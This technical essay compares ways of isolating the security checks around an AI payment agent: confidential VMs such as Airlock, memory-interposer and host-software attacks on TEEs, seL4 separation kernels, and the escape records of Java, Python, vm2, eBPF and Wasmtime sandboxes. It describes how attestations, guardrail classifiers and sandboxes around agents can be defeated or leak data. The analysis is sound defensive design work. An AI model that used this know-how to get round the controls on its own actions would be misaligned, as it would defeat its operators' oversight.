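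Airlock separates the supervisor from the agent, but it doesn't give the evaluators separate virtual machines. The trusted computing base includes the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including its Linux kernel and policy engines. Some of these components run as separate processes, but the file policy engine runs in the same process as the code that carries out its decisions. Abdollahi and colleagues state that if an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, its policies and credentials are no longer protected.

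This arrangement is reasonable for Airlock's own evaluators, which compare file paths and network addresses with lists. The file policy engine added 552 lines of code. An invoice parser written in C would be much riskier, because a flaw in it would let an attacker into the machine that holds the credentials, contained only by ordinary process boundaries. An engineer could instead put the parser in a third confidential virtual machine. MICA, the firmware extension that Airlock builds on, already lets mutually distrusting machines communicate through declared channels, but Abdollahi and colleagues did not build or test this three-machine setup.

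The ledger would remain useful even after a break-in because it sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new HTTPS connection opens only after the service has confirmed the record of it. An attacker who later takes over the Airlock machine can write false records from then on, but can hide at most the last few seconds of other activity. The ledger also ties its signing key to the Airlock machine's attestation, much as the sanctions lookup does in the steps above. An outside party, such as a booking website or a bank, can therefore check that a request came from an agent under a known policy.

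The team had no access to a commercial processor with Arm CCA, so they measured speed on a development board that imitates it in software. Across twelve tasks with six runs each, the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. These times are estimates for future hardware. The team evaluated function and performance, but argued for Airlock's security from its design. That argument doesn't cover physical attacks, denial of service or harmful actions that the policy permits. Stored data also needs further protection because CCA doesn't prevent a host from restoring an old copy of the disk.

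### Physical attacks on protected memory

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access to the server places a small circuit board, an *interposer*, between the processor and its memory.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". Battering RAM gave its developers read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 and extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, with equipment that The Hacker News said cost under 1,000 dollars. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's confidential-computing checks.

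*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted this kind of attack.

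*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which drops some writes to memory so that the processor goes on using old data. It works because the processor can check that data decrypts properly, but not that it is the latest version. In principle, an evaluator could write deny over an old allow, and the processor would still read allow. On TDX, the researchers also forged attestations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited and that the device used in the attack costs under 200 dollars.

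Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers, and that it would not issue a CVE, a public vulnerability number. It also said that an integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. SC Media reports that both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models.

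That position is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre, where a cloud customer mainly fears remote intruders and dishonest administrators. It helps the bank much less if the accounts agent runs in the company's own server room, because the company then has physical access to the machine that is supposed to attest to the company's honesty.

A stolen attestation key also causes harm beyond the machine it came from, because its holder can sign attestations for software that never ran in protected memory. The verifier therefore needs to know which machine signed and who guards it. Intel notes that platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines for the same reason. Both measures require some of the trust in the operator that attestation was meant to replace.

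### Attacks from the host's software

Software attacks weaken the case for this placement more, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against a hostile host. Researchers published several such attacks against AMD processors in 2026.

StackWarp lets a host change a program's execution path inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released updates for its main server processors in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked lets a host read and write protected memory and forge attestations. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for three processor generations. In September, XCA announced Mior, which has similar effects but works differently.

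A decision kernel can refuse attestations from machines whose firmware lacks the relevant repairs, as step 4 above requires. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can defeat this check by extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan. AMD's processors derive their attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can sign attestations as though the machine ran newer, repaired firmware.

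Intel's TDX has had different problems, including the TDXRay attack, which lets a hostile host infer data from a confidential virtual machine by observing its use of shared parts of the processor, such as caches. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write the software inside the machine. Such a leak might reveal to the host details of the invoice or, as with ordinary processes that share caches, a signing key.

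The placement still has some value despite these findings. An administrator can debug an ordinary process with standard tools, but needs a working attack to do the same to an up-to-date confidential virtual machine. The evidence supports using this hardware to make tampering by the operator harder, but counts against treating an attestation as proof in a dispute over large sums.

### What an attestation proves

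Even on sound hardware, an attestation shows only which code the processor loaded. Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise attestations as proof of safety. The guardrails they tested include Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data, and 41% of the examples it labeled unsafe were safe. Each of these errors would still come with a valid attestation. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that users can compute its expected measurement, and a dishonest developer can search that code for ways around the guardrail.

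An attestation also doesn't cover services that the measured code calls. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside provider's servers, and the enclave contained only the code that called it. The same limit would apply to the payment system's language-model judge if its model ran on a provider's servers. The attestation could show that the reviewed adapter ran and contacted the right address, but not that the provider ran the promised model.

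The measurement also describes the program only as it was at startup. If the invoice parser contains a memory error, its measurement still matches the expected value because the reviewed code contains the same error. If a crafted PDF later exploits that error to take over the parser, the measurement doesn't change. The attacker can then use the parser's private key to sign a false allow, which the kernel will accept.

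## The case for a separation kernel

If the invoice parser had a computer to itself, with a single cable to the decision kernel's computer, an attacker who took over the parser could do little except send false verdicts down the cable. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed designing secure systems as if each component had its own computer, then running all the components on one processor. A small separation kernel isolates the components and gives each one an environment indistinguishable from a machine of its own.

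Rushby wanted to fix a problem with earlier security kernels, which enforced one policy on every program. Some programs couldn't do their jobs under that policy. A printer spooler, for instance, had to run at the highest security level to read everybody's files, but the policy forbade it to delete a less secret file after printing. Designers exempted such programs from the policy, so a proof about the kernel no longer covered the whole system.

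A separation kernel leaves all policy to the programs in its partitions. In the payment example, verdicts would pass through it as plain bytes, and only the decision kernel would apply the combining rule. Engineers could therefore verify the separation and the rule independently.

### Proving that there are no other wires

The partitions have to communicate, so engineers need to prove that no channels exist except the declared ones. It is easier to prove that there are no channels at all, so Rushby suggested cutting the declared channels on paper. In software, a channel is an object X that one partition can write and another can read. The engineer replaces X with X₁ in the sender's code and with X₂ in the receiver's. If the two partitions are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

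Rushby's method for showing that isolation, *proof of separability*, has six conditions. Let s be the state of the whole machine, P(s) the part of it that the parser can see, and K(s) the part that the decision kernel can see. When the processor carries out an operation for the parser and the state changes from s to s′, two conditions apply:

P(s′) = op(P(s))

K(s′) = K(s)

The top line requires the effects visible to the parser to be exactly those a private machine would have produced. The bottom line requires that nothing visible to the decision kernel change. The other four conditions impose the same requirements on devices and on the choice of the next operation. For example, a disk that belongs to another partition must not change anything visible to the parser.

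Rushby's example was the Secure User Environment, a working kernel from a British government laboratory. It took up about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It was small because nearly everything was fixed. Each partition kept the same area of memory permanently, and each device belonged to one partition. The designers banned *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets a device write to memory without passing the processor's checks.

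The kernel also had no scheduler. A program ran until it gave up the processor, so an endless loop in one partition stopped all the others. Rushby classed this as a reliability problem, not a security problem, but someone attacking a company's payments may want to stop the other partitions. Later separation kernels usually give each partition fixed time slots, such as 2 milliseconds in every 20. A parser stuck in a loop then wastes only its own slots. Fixed slots also prevent a partition from signaling to the next one by finishing early and handing over its unused time.

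### The payment system as partitions

The table shows one way to divide the payment system. Each entry is a one-way channel, in which one side can write and the other can only read. A request and its reply therefore need two channels.

| Partition | Can read from | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Decision kernel, network filter | Decision kernel, network filter |
| Decision kernel | Agent runtime, all five evaluators | Agent runtime, all five evaluators, bank code |
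| Spending rule | Decision kernel | Decision kernel |
| Sanctions lookup | Decision kernel, list updater | Decision kernel |
| Invoice parser | Decision kernel | Decision kernel |
| Fraud classifier | Decision kernel | Decision kernel |
| Judge's adapter | Decision kernel, network filter | Decision kernel, network filter |
| List updater | Network filter | Sanctions lookup, network filter |
| Bank code | Decision kernel, network filter | Network filter |
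| Network filter | Agent runtime, judge's adapter, list updater, bank code, network driver | The same five |
| Network driver | Network filter | Network filter |

No evaluator has a channel to another evaluator, so a hijacked parser cannot send the judge a false report. The agent runtime has no channel to the bank code, which holds the bank's key. The bank code cannot write to the decision kernel, so a malicious reply from the bank's side cannot reach the kernel. The disadvantage is that news of a failed transfer has to travel by another route.

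The judge's adapter is the only evaluator with a route to the outside. The filter can restrict it to the model provider's address and reject messages in the wrong form. Rushby described a similar component, a *censor*, in a network encryption device. Software on the device's private side was too large to verify, and it needed an unencrypted channel for packet headers. The censor checked that this traffic looked like headers rather than users' data. A censor reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them, because an attacker who had compromised the adapter could still hide a few invoice details in a question that looks ordinary.

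### What researchers have proved about seL4

The strongest evidence that software can enforce such a table comes from seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is a minimal operating-system kernel, with drivers and file systems running outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 is more general than Rushby's kernel because programs can create new threads and channels while they run, but engineers can configure it with a fixed set of partitions. Its developers built their main proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in the same family as LCF.

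They finished the proof of *functional correctness* in July 2009. If A is the abstract specification and C is the kernel's C code, the theorem is

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

This means that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, which rules out buffer overflows, crashes and similar errors in the verified code. Heiser (2026), who leads the UNSW Sydney group that created seL4, reports in *seL4* that the work took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C.

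Correct code can still implement a bad specification. A specification that let every partition write anywhere would satisfy the formula above, so researchers then proved security properties of the specification. Because the code is functionally correct, these properties also hold for it.

*Integrity* concerns changes to data. If component a runs and the state changes from s to s′, then for every object x,

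s′(x) ≠ s(x) ⇒ the policy lets a change x

A related theorem, *authority confinement*, states that no component ever gains more access than the policy predicts, however long the system runs.

*Confidentiality* concerns what a component u can learn. Write s ≈ᵤ t if u cannot distinguish states s and t. If the states differ only in components that the policy keeps from influencing u, then

s ≈ᵤ t ⇒ run(s) ≈ᵤ run(t)

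The version proved for seL4 is *intransitive*, meaning that information may go from the parser to the decision kernel and from there to the bank code, even if the parser has no direct channel to the bank code. The Australian research institute NICTA (2013) presented this theorem for 8,830 lines of C, with DMA disabled and no device interrupts delivered.

The compiler that turns C into machine code could still introduce an error. For some processors, an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the C code, which extends the chain:

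behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

seL4 now has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and well over a million lines of proof. It has to stay small because, as Heiser explains, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal, independent parts would in theory reduce the effort from n² to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

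Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, since the parts together are nearly always larger than the original. The estimate still supports partitioning the payment system, because engineers can verify the decision kernel without also verifying a PDF parser.

The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, claims in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. It also reports defects in unverified configurations and in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own record, but it is more informative than a bare claim of zero defects because it compares verified and unverified code.

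### What the proofs assume

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code to be correct. They also assume that the hardware works as described and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. One part of the argument about virtual memory depends on people having listed every necessary condition, because the proof assistant does not check the list for completeness.

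These assumptions have failed in practice. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with certain access rights could crash the kernel by asking it to clean the cache for memory that was no longer in use. The flaw affected verified 32-bit Arm configurations because the proofs had assumed that cache operations were correct. Components built with the project's two main frameworks, CAmkES and Microkit, don't receive the access rights needed for the attack. Developers fixed more flaws in version 17.0.0, after an audit of code outside the proofs. The foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of them.

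The assumption about DMA is the hardest for the payment system to meet, because the system needs a network card. The card writes incoming packets straight into memory at addresses its driver supplies, so a hostile driver could make it overwrite the decision kernel's stored verdicts. The proofs apply only if engineers have verified the driver or kept DMA devices out. Many machines have an *IOMMU*, a circuit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations covers it.

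A small driver makes verification more realistic. Heiser's group wrote a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, its operating system on top of seL4, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775 lines. A fraud classifier that needs a graphics processor would be much harder to accommodate, since graphics processors also use DMA and have enormous drivers. Putting that classifier on another machine would be simpler.

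The confidentiality proof does not cover timing. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that one program can signal to another by changing what is in the processor's caches, even if they share no memory. An attacker who controlled both the invoice parser and the judge's adapter could in principle use this to pass invoice details from the parser to the adapter, and then send them out. To prevent this, the kernel has to divide the caches or clear them between time slots, and then wait until a fixed moment before it starts the next partition. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors his group studied lack some of the necessary instructions. A research processor based on RISC-V, an open processor design, has them, but the proofs that use them are still in progress. Work to stop timing from leaking information backwards along a one-way channel is also in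 progress.

To prove the decision kernel correct, engineers also need to know exactly what seL4 does when the decision kernel waits for a message. Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that seL4's specification matches the manual's description of the system calls involved, although proofs for some cases are nearly complete. Until someone does, a proof of the decision kernel has to assume that the manual is right.

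### Which processors the proofs cover

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its later announcement that Proofcraft, a verification company, had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correspondence | Virtual machines in a verified configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, without virtual machines | Yes, without virtual machines | Yes, but with functional correctness only |
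| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021 | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except for a faster path for common messages | No | No | No |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reports the binary result for RISC-V. The foundation's list of configurations does not include that result.

All these proofs apply to a single processor core. The existing multicore configurations are unverified, though researchers are working on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Time limits are also only partly verified. An seL4 configuration for mixed-criticality systems can limit a driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft has proved that configuration's functional correctness on RISC-V but not yet on 64-bit Arm.

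A company with ordinary Intel or AMD servers therefore gets the weakest guarantees. seL4's C code for these processors matches its specification, but the isolation proofs do not cover them. If the invoice parser needs Linux, it has to run in a virtual machine, which the verified x86 configuration does not include. Version 16.0.0 fixed a serious flaw in x86 virtual machine support that let an attacker who controlled both a virtual machine and the program managing it run code inside seL4. The better choice is 64-bit Arm, because its security proofs cover a configuration that supports virtual machines.

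### Capabilities and the system description

seL4 controls access through *capabilities*. A capability combines a reference to an object with a set of rights over it, such as the right to read a page of memory or send a message. seL4 keeps the capabilities in its own memory, and a program can refer to them only by number. If the parser has capabilities numbered 1 to 5, it cannot forge a sixth.

On Linux, by contrast, a program can name any file, and the system checks whether the program's user has permission to open it. Suppose the parser calls a logging service to write a message to the file that holds the company's spending limits. The service has permission to write there, so it may overwrite the limits on the parser's behalf. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* attack. With capabilities, the parser would have to give the service a capability for the file, which the parser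 doesn't have.

A real system has too many capabilities to set up by hand. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a drone's mission computer that needed tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Its engineers drew the system as boxes and arrows in CAmkES, much like the partition table above. CAmkES generated the communication code and a full list of objects and capabilities in a language called capDL. It also generated proofs that the list matched the drawing. When the machine started, a verified program created exactly the objects and capabilities on the list.

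The partition table can therefore serve as the configuration, and a reviewer can see which components can communicate without reading the evaluators' code. The list of verified configurations includes this start-up step only for one 32-bit Arm board. The proofs also don't establish that the company specified the right channels. If someone mistakenly gives the parser a channel to the bank code, seL4 will let the parser use it.

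For confidentiality, engineers also have to assign the partitions to *domains*, which take turns running in fixed time slots. The foundation's proof covers leaks between domains but not between two programs in the same domain.

### What a hijacked parser can still send

Suppose a crafted PDF takes over the parser, which has capabilities for its own memory, for reading the current request and for sending a message to the decision kernel. Authority confinement prevents the attacker from obtaining any other capabilities. Integrity means the attacker can change only the parser's own state and, by sending a message, the message buffer and the waiting state of the decision kernel's thread. The attacker cannot change the other four verdicts or the combining rule.

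The attacker can put anything in that message. If every verdict has a fixed length, with one byte for the answer followed by the request hash and the nonce, the decision kernel can reject malformed messages with a few comparisons. seL4 can also label each message with a number identifying the capability used to send it. The sender cannot change this number, so the parser cannot pose as the sanctions lookup.

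An attacker who controls an evaluator can still return a well-formed false verdict, stay silent, or try to leak data through timing. Under deny-overrides, a false verdict can block a payment but cannot cancel another evaluator's deny. The proof of that rule depends on a compromised evaluator controlling only its own answer, which seL4's integrity theorem establishes for the configurations it covers.

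### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known practical test of this design came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

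Engineers then used seL4 to partition the mission computer. On the programme's quadcopter, which had the same basic structure, a Linux virtual machine ran the camera software and other untrusted code. A separate component checked that commands were authentic and was the only route from that virtual machine to the flight computer. The virtual machine corresponds to the partition for the invoice parser, and the checking component to the decision kernel.

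In a 2015 trial, the attackers had six weeks and started with access to the partition that ran the camera software, but they could not reach the flight controls from there. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to try to take over an seL4-based drone, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

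These tests are more relevant to evaluator placement than Dobrin and Chmiel's attacks on their authorization kernel, because the attackers here started inside a component that the designers expected to be compromised. The results don't isolate the effect of seL4, since the engineers also replaced some components with more carefully built software. They also don't rule out attacks that the teams didn't think of. But Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, which suggests that a company can divide an existing system this way without employing experts in formal proof.

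### How many Linux flaws the design would stop

Evaluators in ordinary Linux processes all depend on the Linux kernel. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much of the risk from this shared dependence a microkernel would remove. They took Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in the public CVE database and judged what would have happened with each one in a system built on a microkernel.

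They concluded that a microkernel design alone would have prevented 29% of the flaws, and a verified microkernel 40%. Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits* quotes their finding that the design would have reduced 57% of the flaws to low severity or less, including those it would have prevented, and that only 4% would have remained critical.

The main reason to use a separation kernel is that a faulty driver runs in its own partition instead of in the kernel. An error in a Linux network driver can give an attacker control of every process on the machine, but on a microkernel it gives the attacker control of only the driver's partition. In the payment system, that partition could still interrupt all network traffic, and it could do much worse through DMA unless an IOMMU limited the network card's access to memory.

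The percentages are judgments about hypothetical systems, and Heiser has a stake in the result. The study counts the flaws that a microkernel would have stopped, but not the new ones that its components might introduce. The general conclusion is easy to believe because seL4 is about a thousandth the size of Linux, but the exact figures are less certain.

### The US protection profile

The US government once certified separation kernels as products. In 2007, the National Security Agency (NSA) published a *protection profile*, a standard set of security requirements, for separation kernels in high-risk environments. In 2008, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B became the first kernel certified under it.

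The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 because a kernel's conformance alone did not give it enough confidence that a larger system built on that kernel would protect national security information. This is consistent with Rushby's design, in which the programs inside the partitions have to enforce the policy. A certified kernel would isolate the sanctions lookup from the other evaluators, but it wouldn't stop the lookup from searching an outdated list.

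A certificate is also weaker evidence than a proof that covers the code. Heiser notes that commercial microkernel systems, including Green Hills' INTEGRITY family, have had critical vulnerabilities.

### AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Tencent, applies similar ideas directly to AI agents. It proposes a four-layer operating system.

The lowest layer, the *Ghost Kernel*, resembles a separation kernel. It allocates memory, gives out fixed time slices and measures the software it loads. Each agent runs in a *capsule* without the usual system calls for opening files, making network connections or starting programs. Before it starts, the agent must submit a *manifest* listing the functions its task needs, and the system gives the capsule only those functions. The accounts agent's manifest might include reading invoices and proposing transfers, with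 a person's approval required for each transfer.

A layer called the *Logic Shutter* checks each operation against the manifest and the organisation's policy. If it allows the operation, a gateway that holds the credentials carries it out. The evaluators and the decision kernel would both belong in the Logic Shutter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this layer is more complex than the Ghost Kernel, and that everything depends on it. They recommend splitting it into components for files, web requests, models and the core policy, each in its own isolated domain, which would separate the evaluators from the decision kernel.

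Zhao and colleagues describe AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no working system, proof, attack test or speed measurement. They say that the Ghost Kernel should be small enough to verify, like seL4. But its security also depends on hardware isolation, and AMD's SEV, one of the mechanisms they name, has had the flaws described in the previous section. AgenticOS shows that some designers of agent systems now favour this layout, but the evidence that it works still comes from drones and helicopters.

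## Whether containment inside one runtime holds against hostile code

Containment and isolation both depend on a boundary that an attacker may break. In the earlier risk calculation, q was the chance that an attacker with code execution in one evaluator also reaches the kernel. The case for one runtime holds only if q is about as low for containment as for isolation.

Nobody has measured q for either containment or isolation, so the evidence is each mechanism's record, judged by the same standard. That record would favour containment if a sandbox inside the runtime had faced hostile code for years with few escapes, and if the fixes had held. It would favour isolation if the sandbox's design kept causing escapes, or if its own maintainers told users to run hostile code somewhere else.

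Whether containment holds also depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who sends a crafted PDF chooses only the data that the invoice parser reads, but one who poisons a package, as in the LiteLLM attack, chooses the code and can write whatever program is most likely to break the sandbox.

### Sandboxes inside Java, Python and JavaScript

Java's Security Manager dates from the first version of the language, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets. Before a library method opened a file or a network connection, it called the Security Manager to check whether the calling code had permission. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's removal, explains that this approach was feasible when Java's library had only eight packages. By 2024, more than 1,000 methods had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges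 temporarily (Mullan and Buckley, 2024, *JEP 486*).

The permissions were also hard to set. The Security Manager checked all the code that led to an operation, so an application often needed the permissions of every library it used. Few developers turned it on, and most who did granted every permission. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager.

The maintainers acted because the mechanism was a lot of work to maintain and little used, not because of one particular escape, although Mullan and Buckley mention tests that guard against past escapes by applets. They now advise developers to sandbox Java programs from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system features such as seccomp. Java's experience is strong evidence against spreading permission checks through a large library, but weaker evidence against a boundary that only a few functions cross.

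Python's attempts to contain untrusted code also failed. A change to the language's class system broke its built-in restricted mode. Victor Stinner later began pysandbox, which tried to hide dangerous functions from untrusted code. After three years' work, Stinner (2013) called it "broken by design" in *The pysandbox project is broken*. Attackers in a security challenge had found two flaws in less than a day. One exposed the contents of files through error messages, and the other exposed the trusted program's variables through Python's debugging information.

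Each repair took away more of the language, until untrusted code could not even delete a dictionary entry. The sandbox still depended on the whole interpreter, and just two of the interpreter's directories held more than 126,000 lines of C. Stinner concluded that developers should put the entire Python process in an external sandbox. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, has a similar design that runs untrusted code in a subprocess while an outer process controls all its input and output.

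vm2, a JavaScript library, runs untrusted code in the same Node.js process as the application. It puts a *proxy*, an object that intercepts every use of another object, around everything that passes between the two. In July 2023 its creator, Patrik Simek, ended the project because of an escape so complicated that, in Simek's words, "fixing it seems impossible". Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* listed two critical flaws that would get no patch.

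After work on vm2 resumed, heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported a new critical escape in January 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 entries for 2026. Some describe only a crash or a leak, and others apply only if the developer has exposed a powerful module. But at least eight describe a gap in an earlier fix, including the fix for one of the two flaws from 2023. Two escapes affect vm2 on Node.js 26, and at least one of them depends on how that version's JavaScript engine updates built-in objects. A sandbox like this can therefore fail when the underlying language changes.

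The vm2 maintainers now tell users to expect new bypasses. They recommend stronger isolation for code from untrusted sources, but still consider vm2 suitable for plugins by vetted authors when used alongside other protections. That might include a spending rule written by the company's own staff, but it would not include an adapter with dozens of packages from the internet.

Python and JavaScript let a program inspect and change almost anything it can reach, so a sandbox has to find and block every route to the objects it protects. A decision kernel written in Python therefore cannot reliably contain a Python evaluator running in the same process. WebAssembly avoids this particular problem because a module can call only the functions its host passes to it.

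### The eBPF verifier

eBPF, the Linux mechanism that AgentKernel uses to restrict tools, is the closest large-scale case of checked plugins inside a privileged runtime. eBPF programs run in the Linux kernel's own memory, and a component called the *verifier* examines each one before it loads.

The verifier works through the program's possible paths without running it. At each step it records what kind of value every register holds and the range in which a number can lie. If a program reads byte i of a 64-byte buffer, the verifier has to establish on every path that

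0 ≤ i ≤ 63

It also rejects programs that might never finish, that read memory before writing to it, or that pass the wrong kind of value to one of the kernel's functions.

If the verifier calculates a range wrongly, it can accept a program that reads or writes outside the buffer. In 2021, Manfred Paul reported that the verifier miscalculated ranges after certain 32-bit operations (CVE-2021-3490), which could let an ordinary user run code in the kernel. In 2023, Google engineers found a different error, CVE-2023-2163, through automated testing. The verifier skips paths it considers equivalent to ones it has already checked, and it was skipping some that were not. An attacker could use this to read and write kernel memory and escape from a container.

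*Kernel Extension Verification Is Untenable* (Jia et al., 2023) argues that Linux should stop relying on this approach. The verifier has grown from about 2,000 lines of code to well over 10,000, and each new eBPF feature adds more. It also checks a program's calls to the kernel's helper functions but not the C code inside those functions. Jia and colleagues propose that developers write the programs in safe Rust, with a few runtime checks.

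One argument for keeping the verifier is that, for many tasks, the alternative is an ordinary kernel module that nothing checks. Researchers can also verify parts of the verifier. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan et al., 2023) presents a tool that extracts the range calculations from the Linux source code and checks them against a formal specification. The tool found new bugs in older versions and proved the calculations sound in the latest version examined. The proof covers only those calculations, and the 2023 error was in how the verifier decides which paths to skip.

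Linux's developers kept eBPF, but since version 5.16 the default configuration has prevented ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. According to the configuration file, such users could exploit weaknesses in speculative execution. The verifier now mostly protects administrators from their own mistakes, which is useful but much less than the case for a shared runtime requires.

### Wasmtime's security advisories

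WebAssembly is a better candidate because its designers intended it for untrusted code from the start. But on 9 April 2026, the maintainers of Wasmtime, one of the main engines for running it outside a browser, published 12 security advisories, two of them critical (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*).

Both critical flaws were compiler errors that could let a module reach memory outside its sandbox. One was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on 64-bit Arm processors. The Linux vendor SUSE explains that the compiled code could check one address and then use another, which let a module read and write any of the host's memory. In the payment example, this would expose the other four verdicts and the combining rule.

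The flaw affected only modules that used 64-bit memory addresses, and only if the operator had switched off one of two protections that Wasmtime offers. A parser compiled in the usual way, for 32-bit WebAssembly memory, was not exposed. The other critical flaw was in Winch, an alternative compiler that users have to select.

According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), Wasmtime's own team found 11 of these 12 flaws in about three weeks using new tools based on language models. The 12 advisories were three times the project's total for 2025. The flaws were already in the code, so Wasmtime was less secure in March than the repaired versions are. Attackers can run similar tools, so a company that embeds Wasmtime in its decision kernel has to install such repairs quickly.

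Other advisories in 2026 were less serious:

- In January, a flaw on x86-64 processors could crash the program or load a value from outside the sandbox that the module then didn't use, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.
- On 30 April, the project released further repairs for flaws rated moderate at worst, as announced in Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30*.
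- In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53648 · Crates.Io · Wasmtime-Wasi* (2026) recorded a medium-severity flaw in the component that gives modules files and other system services. An invoice parser that imports none of those services should not be exposed to it.

This record looks very different from vm2's. The escapes came from particular compiler errors, which engineers could fix without removing features from the module, and the maintainers still present the sandbox as a security boundary. Compiler errors are hard to exploit with a PDF alone, because the attacker can only steer the parser's existing instructions, and those must already contain the miscompiled pattern. An attacker who supplies a poisoned library can put the pattern in the library's code.

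### Checking the compiler's output

A team that wants contained evaluators doesn't have to trust the compiler. It can check the machine code that comes out. For every address a that the code uses to reach the module's memory, the checker has to establish that

start ≤ a < start + reserved size

where the reserved region includes empty space that stops the program if it touches it. The checker also has to confirm that jumps and returns stay within the module's permitted code. This is much easier than proving that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program, because the code may calculate the wrong invoice total and still stay in its sandbox.

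Johnson and colleagues built such a checker, VeriWasm, in 2021 for x86-64 code from the Lucet compiler. In principle, a similar tool for Arm would have rejected code with April's Cranelift flaw, because that code checked one address and used another. In 2022, Bosamiya, Lim and Parno instead presented a compiler, vWasm, with a machine-checked proof that whatever it produces stays inside the sandbox. Crocus, which VanHattum and colleagues presented in 2024, checks the individual rules Cranelift uses to translate operations into machine instructions. It reproduced three known bugs and found two new ones.

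These tools are the best answer to the record of failed sandboxes, but an ordinary Wasmtime installation includes neither VeriWasm nor vWasm. A proof about compiled code also doesn't cover the functions that the host supplies to a module. If the kernel gives the parser a function for reading the invoice and that function doesn't check the length, compiling the module correctly won't fix the error.

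Firefox shows that containment is practical for the kind of component that worries payment engineers. Since 2021 it has compiled several C and C++ libraries, including a spelling checker and an XML parser, through WebAssembly and run them inside a larger process. Its tool for this, RLBox, marks everything that comes back from a library as untrusted, and browser code that uses this data without a check won't compile. But Mozilla doesn't rely on WebAssembly alone, since Firefox also runs the larger process in an operating-system sandbox.

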